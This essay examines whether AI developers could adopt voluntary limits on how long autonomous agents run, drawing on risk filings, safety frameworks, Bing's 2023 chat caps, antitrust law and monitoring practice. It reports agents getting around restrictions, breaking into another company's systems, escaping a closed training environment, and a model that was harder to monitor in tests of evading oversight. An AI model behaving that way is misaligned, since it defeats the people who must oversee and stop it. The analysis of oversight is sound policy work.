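Anthropic warns investors about the same features it sells to customers. In its prospectus, the company describes agents that have deep access to customers' systems and can run for days at a time, and says that customers could bring legal claims over what the agents do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the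 335-page filing. One is that AI systems that act "with less human oversight" could do harm at scale without anyone intervening. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks the harm is.

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question and that OpenAI is facing a lawsuit over attacks by its agents. Anthropic says in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Most buyers face smaller losses, but a customer that can't tell whether it or the developer would be liable has reason to keep a person involved.

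Buyers want to decide for themselves when that person gets involved. In VentureBeat's survey, the median enterprise used three platforms for managing agents at once, partly because enterprises didn't trust any one vendor's security and permission controls and wanted to impose their own. Such a customer might pay for an agent that asks before it sends a payment or deletes a database, but refuse to buy one that stops just because it has been running for an hour.

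## Whether developers could keep to a voluntary limit on run length

A developer could limit run length on its own, agree on a limit with its rivals, or let each customer choose one. A developer acting on its own needs nobody's permission, but customers who want longer runs can switch to a rival. If its rivals agree to the same limit, those customers have fewer alternatives, but the agreement may break competition law. Letting customers choose loses the developer very little business, because anyone who wants overnight runs can leave the limit unset.

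Customers can already limit their own agents in several products, for example by setting a maximum number of turns for a goal in Claude Code or a spending cap in Cursor. These settings protect careful customers from wasted money and bad work. They do much less to protect outsiders, such as the police in Philadelphia who received a false tip from an agent, because outsiders can't control them.

A developer could also turn on a limit by default and let customers turn it off. Claude Code's approval requests work this way, and experienced users often turn them off. A default time limit would probably stay on mainly for people whose runs are short anyway, since anyone who wants the agent to work all night has a reason to turn it off.

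### What the safety frameworks require

A developer would most naturally promise such a limit in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains no limit on how long an agent may run. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering among other things any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. Anthropic also plans to log all critical activities in its own AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour. These measures create a record of long runs that people may review afterwards, but they don't interrupt the runs.

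In an April 2025 update to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI listed "Long-range Autonomy" as one of its research categories, which are areas that could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an agent that wrecks one company's database would fall far below that threshold.

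OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) counts the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model as a loss of control. An agent that runs for a month but stops when told to would not meet this definition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes isolated test environments, close monitoring of models used inside the company, and safeguards for products on release.

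The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise set its thresholds by what a model can do, and it added scenarios in which a model might interfere with people's ability to direct it or shut it down. All three companies have written much more about their ability to stop an agent than about when to stop one.

Anthropic once made a promise that resembled a voluntary limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others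 went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic dropped the promise after less than two and a half years, before it had to keep it. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen. Anthropic still says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer, but this leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

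A run-length limit in the same document would be easy to change. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, and Anthropic only has to publish it by the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026, though many of the changes were clarifications. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the change doesn't increase the overall risk.

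### Two companies and one limit

A hypothetical example shows why a developer might want leeway in a voluntary limit. Companies A and B each earn $10 billion a year from agents, and 20% of that comes from runs longer than eight hours. If only one company limited runs to eight hours, customers who account for half of its revenue from those longer runs, or $1 billion a year, would switch to the other.

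| | B has no limit | B has the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A has no limit | A $10 billion, B $10 billion | A $11 billion, B $9 billion |
| A has the limit | A $9 billion, B $11 billion | A $10 billion, B $10 billion |

A earns $1 billion more without the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so neither will adopt one if they care only about revenue. If both adopted it, neither would lose customers to the other, but customers might buy less from both. If customers cut their spending on long runs by a quarter, each company would lose $500 million.

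The incentive to cheat on a shared limit also depends on how quickly the other developer responds. If A drops its limit and B takes a year to respond, A gains $1 billion, but if B notices and drops its own limit within a month, A gains only about $83 million. B would soon hear if A's agents no longer stopped after eight hours, but a private exemption for one large customer could stay hidden for much longer. A third developer without a limit would also take customers from both.

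Acting alone costs A less than the $1 billion in revenue it loses. If computing costs A half of what it charges, its profit falls by only $500 million. A company short of computing might lose even less, because it could sell the freed capacity. Anthropic was in roughly that position in the third quarter of 2026, when it rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice.

Liability could reverse the result. Suppose A had to pay for the damage its agents do, and long runs carried a 3% chance each year of a $50 billion judgment. A limit that removed this risk would save an expected $1.5 billion a year, so A would do better to adopt it even if B did not. Liability would be less of a deterrent to a company that would go bankrupt long before it had paid $50 billion.

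With insurance, A would pay an annual premium for the same risk. It would gain from the limit if its insurer charged $1.2 billion less to cover agents that stop after eight hours. But the insurer would need to know how much damage long runs do, and Anthropic doubts that even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident.

Customers' own rules could help too. A bank that forbids its staff to leave an agent unattended for more than eight hours has no reason to move to B for longer runs. If such rules were common enough that A would lose only a tenth of its long-run revenue to B, being the only one to limit run length would cost A $200 million. A law covering both companies would do more, because it would also prevent either from dropping the limit when the other was slow to notice.

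### Whether demand wears a limit away

A company can also raise a limit a little at a time, which the example doesn't consider. The speaker in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* expected commercial pressure to loosen approval rules in this way, and Shavit and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, expected it to weaken monitoring. Anthropic used much the same reasoning to explain why it gave up its promise to pause.

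On this view, the limit rises in steps, without any manager having to decide that it was a mistake. An eight-hour limit becomes twelve hours when a better model comes out, then sixteen, enough for a whole night, when a rival offers sixteen. Each increase looks reasonable because the previous one did no visible harm. Bad publicity may not stop the increases. Even after an agent deleted somebody's entire inbox overnight, Gizmodo described always-on agents as the feature that the big companies had been chasing since OpenClaw, and thought OpenAI was starting to fall behind.

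The best-documented test of this prediction is Microsoft's limit on its Bing chatbot in 2023. The limit applied to conversations, in which a person reads every reply, but Microsoft adopted it voluntarily because long sessions went wrong. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reported on 17 February that users found the chatbot moody. The chatbot was just over a week old and had no limit on chat length.

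The same day, Microsoft announced a limit of five chat turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. Its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*, told users that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model." After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the model's record of the conversation.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
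|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | Not stated | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft first raised its limit on Bing chats four days after imposing it, according to Comeau (2023) in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash on social media and quoted the Bing team, which said it intended to "bring back longer chats" responsibly. Digital Trends reported that Microsoft raised the limit to 60 turns a day because of users' interest. It also quoted the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi, who cited the engineers' "steady progress" on quality for the March increase.

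The later increases were larger. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported a limit of 20 turns per session at the end of March, after Microsoft had tested the change. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* later reported a limit of 30 turns, six times what it had been 104 days earlier.

This history fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that demand alone raised the limit. Microsoft had introduced the limit because the model became confused, so it had good reason to relax it as the model improved. Customers also wanted longer chats, and either cause could explain the later increases. The first increase looks more like a response to demand, since four days is little time to repair a model, though it added only one turn.

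A more reliable model would justify longer agent runs if the limit were meant to stop errors from building up, but much less so if it were meant to catch unwanted plans. A developer that wanted its limit to outlast the next model would have to state in advance what evidence would justify raising it. In its announcement, Microsoft said only that it would explore expanding the caps as feedback came in.

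### Whether a limit is cheap

Microsoft argued that its limit would inconvenience few users, because its data showed that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The same argument could be made for agents. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and fewer than one in a thousand last two hours. A developer could set a limit that most customers would never notice, and the few who reached it could continue as soon as somebody had looked at the work.

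Anthropic published the 45-second figure but did not draw this conclusion from it. Microsoft's experience is a reason for caution. If Microsoft counted both sides' messages, a chat of 50 messages had 25 turns. By June, the limit was 30 turns, so within four months Microsoft had raised it enough to allow chats that it had described as only one in a hundred.

A count of turns is also a poor guide to revenue. If 1% of a developer's customers use long runs and each spends fifty times as much as an ordinary customer, they provide about a third of the revenue. Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers together spent at least $2.5 billion in a year. If many of them run agents overnight, a limit that affects one turn in a thousand could put a large part of that spending at risk. The usage studies can't settle the question because they mostly leave out scheduled and scripted runs.

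The limit costs more each year as revenue from long runs grows. In the example, suppose A's revenue from long runs doubles annually while the rest grows by 20%. After two years, A earns $19.5 billion, of which $8 billion comes from long runs. If A alone keeps to the limit, it now loses $4 billion, or about a fifth of its revenue, compared with a tenth at the start. Shareholders will ask about a loss of that size.

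This is also a reason to set a limit early, because customers who have never had week-long runs have not yet reorganized their work around them. But the companies that would have to set the limit have advertised runs of a day or more since late 2025, so the easiest time to set one has passed.

### Whether length is the wrong thing to limit

Anthropic describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which implies that a time limit restricts the wrong thing. Anthropic makes this argument against rules requiring people to approve every action and doesn't discuss limits on run length, but the same reasoning applies. An eight-hour limit would come too late to stop an agent that deletes a customer's database in its first minute, and it would interrupt one that could copy files harmlessly for a week.

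Anthropic recommends that developers give users a trustworthy view of what their agents are doing and a simple way to redirect them, and train models to stop and ask when they are unsure. Unlike a time limit, these measures still let an agent work all night, so a developer that adopts them doesn't lose its best customers to a rival. It may even gain some, because many buyers worry about what an unsupervised agent might do.

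The argument is strongest for programming. Anthropic explains that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. In other fields, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. Being able to intervene also requires someone to be awake and paying attention, which a customer who leaves an agent running overnight wants to avoid.

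In 2026, OpenAI had to choose a remedy when one of its long-running models misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had designed to work autonomously for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. Earlier models had usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it, and once succeeded after an hour.

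OpenAI paused access to the model. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI's reason, which is close to Osogami's argument, is that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access without adding a time limit.

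OpenAI accepts that run length matters, writing that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. But it chose to pause runs based on the agent's behaviour rather than elapsed time. A half-hour limit might have interrupted the model before it got past the restriction, unless the next run resumed the attempt. An eight-hour limit would have made no difference. For this kind of failure, a working monitor is better than any limit loose enough for customers to accept.

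The episode also shows that a developer will interrupt long runs for safety. It is weaker evidence of what developers would do with commercial products, because the pause inconvenienced OpenAI's researchers and drove no paying customers to a rival. Even in this case, OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. The company says this has not weakened protection, but in a commercial product such adjustments would continue for years.

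### What changed after the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into another company's systems. Some observers called this a "warning shot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In response, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting for more secure computers. Axios reported that OpenAI had also delayed GPT-6 Astra for more safety tests.

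OpenAI slowed down although its rivals had not agreed to do the same, which suggests that competition still leaves room for some restraint. But the slowdown lasted only weeks and came soon after a public failure, and OpenAI could expect to make up some of the lost time. A run-length limit would cost a developer money every day, including in years when nothing had gone wrong.

The new measures included no limit on run length, and OpenAI's plans for longer-running products did not visibly change. About a month after the disclosure, code for the unreleased Persistent mode appeared in Codex. Astra came out on 3 September with features that support long sessions. At its launch, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that as models do more autonomously, "we have to be able to trust them more". OpenAI has also explained to developers how it secures the persistent agents it runs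 itself.

OpenAI focused on monitoring. Under the August rules, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, long enough to make 720 tool calls at a rate of one every five seconds.

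OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers. At the OpenAI researchers' rate, an eight-hour run costs about $770, so monitoring would add $154, less than the roughly $267 for an engineer who checks every half hour. At the compiler's lower rate of $30, it would add $6. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's estimate concerns its own research, but it helps explain why a developer would choose automatic monitoring over a limit that requires the customer to return and check. Monitoring is also an expense that a competitor could cut, as Shavit and colleagues predicted.

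Monitoring helps only if somebody can act on it in time. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. At one tool call every five seconds, it could have taken 1,800 actions in the 2.5 hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI has more experience of stopping agents than almost any customer. Counted from the moment the agent got online, a two-hour limit would have ended the run half an hour sooner, and an eight-hour limit would have made no difference.

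OpenAI has since made stopping much faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. But the 35 seconds don't include the time spent noticing the problem and working out what to do, which must account for most of a delay of hours. The central system covers OpenAI's research systems, not the agents that the company's customers run.

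Problems with an agent may become harder to notice. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was more difficult to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. This is the best reason to keep a time limit in addition to monitoring. A time limit enforced by the harness doesn't depend on interpreting what the agent is doing, so it still works when the monitor misses something. The limit could be long, perhaps a day of active running time since a person last checked on the agent. It would catch few failures early, but it would prevent an agent that nobody had flagged from running for a month.

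### Agreeing on a limit without breaking the law

If developers can't keep to a limit alone, they could adopt one together, but this is legally risky in the United States. US competition (antitrust) law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise not to sell runs longer than eight hours would restrict something customers want to buy. A good purpose is not always a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe construction.

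*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

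Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to object to any joint announcement about run length. A limit might be easier to challenge in court than a general slowdown, because customers could point to a specific feature they had lost and estimate its price. Developers could reply that an unattended agent can harm people who never bought it, but they would have to argue this in court after adopting the limit.

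An antitrust waiver is far from certain. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could identify which kinds of cooperation are likely to be safe. Sharing evidence about how lengthy runs fail would probably be easier to defend than agreeing on a number of hours, and each company could then set its own limit.

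A limit could also spread through Anthropic's policy, which commits the company to a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard under two conditions. There must be strong evidence that the safeguard reduces the main risks much better than Anthropic's own, and matching it must cost no more than it cost the rival. In the invented example, B would give up $1 billion by copying A's limit, the same amount A gave up by going first, so the cost condition could be met. It would be harder to show that an eight-hour limit greatly reduces catastrophic risk. A company that announces "we will if they will" may not be entirely safe legally either, since the subscribers' lawsuit cites public statements as evidence of an agreement.

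Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves to restrict their products. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, with independent auditors or standards bodies filling the gap in the meantime. GovAI notes that voluntary safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But no leading developer has put a run-length limit in its framework, so legislators have no existing practice to copy.

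Stan reports that American lawmakers are pushing for a different measure, kill switches that would let people shut an AI system down. This is closer to Anthropic's view than to Osogami's, and developers should find it easier to accept, since they would lose no customers over a switch that nobody uses. But a developer could comply fully and still sell an agent that runs for months without anyone checking its work.
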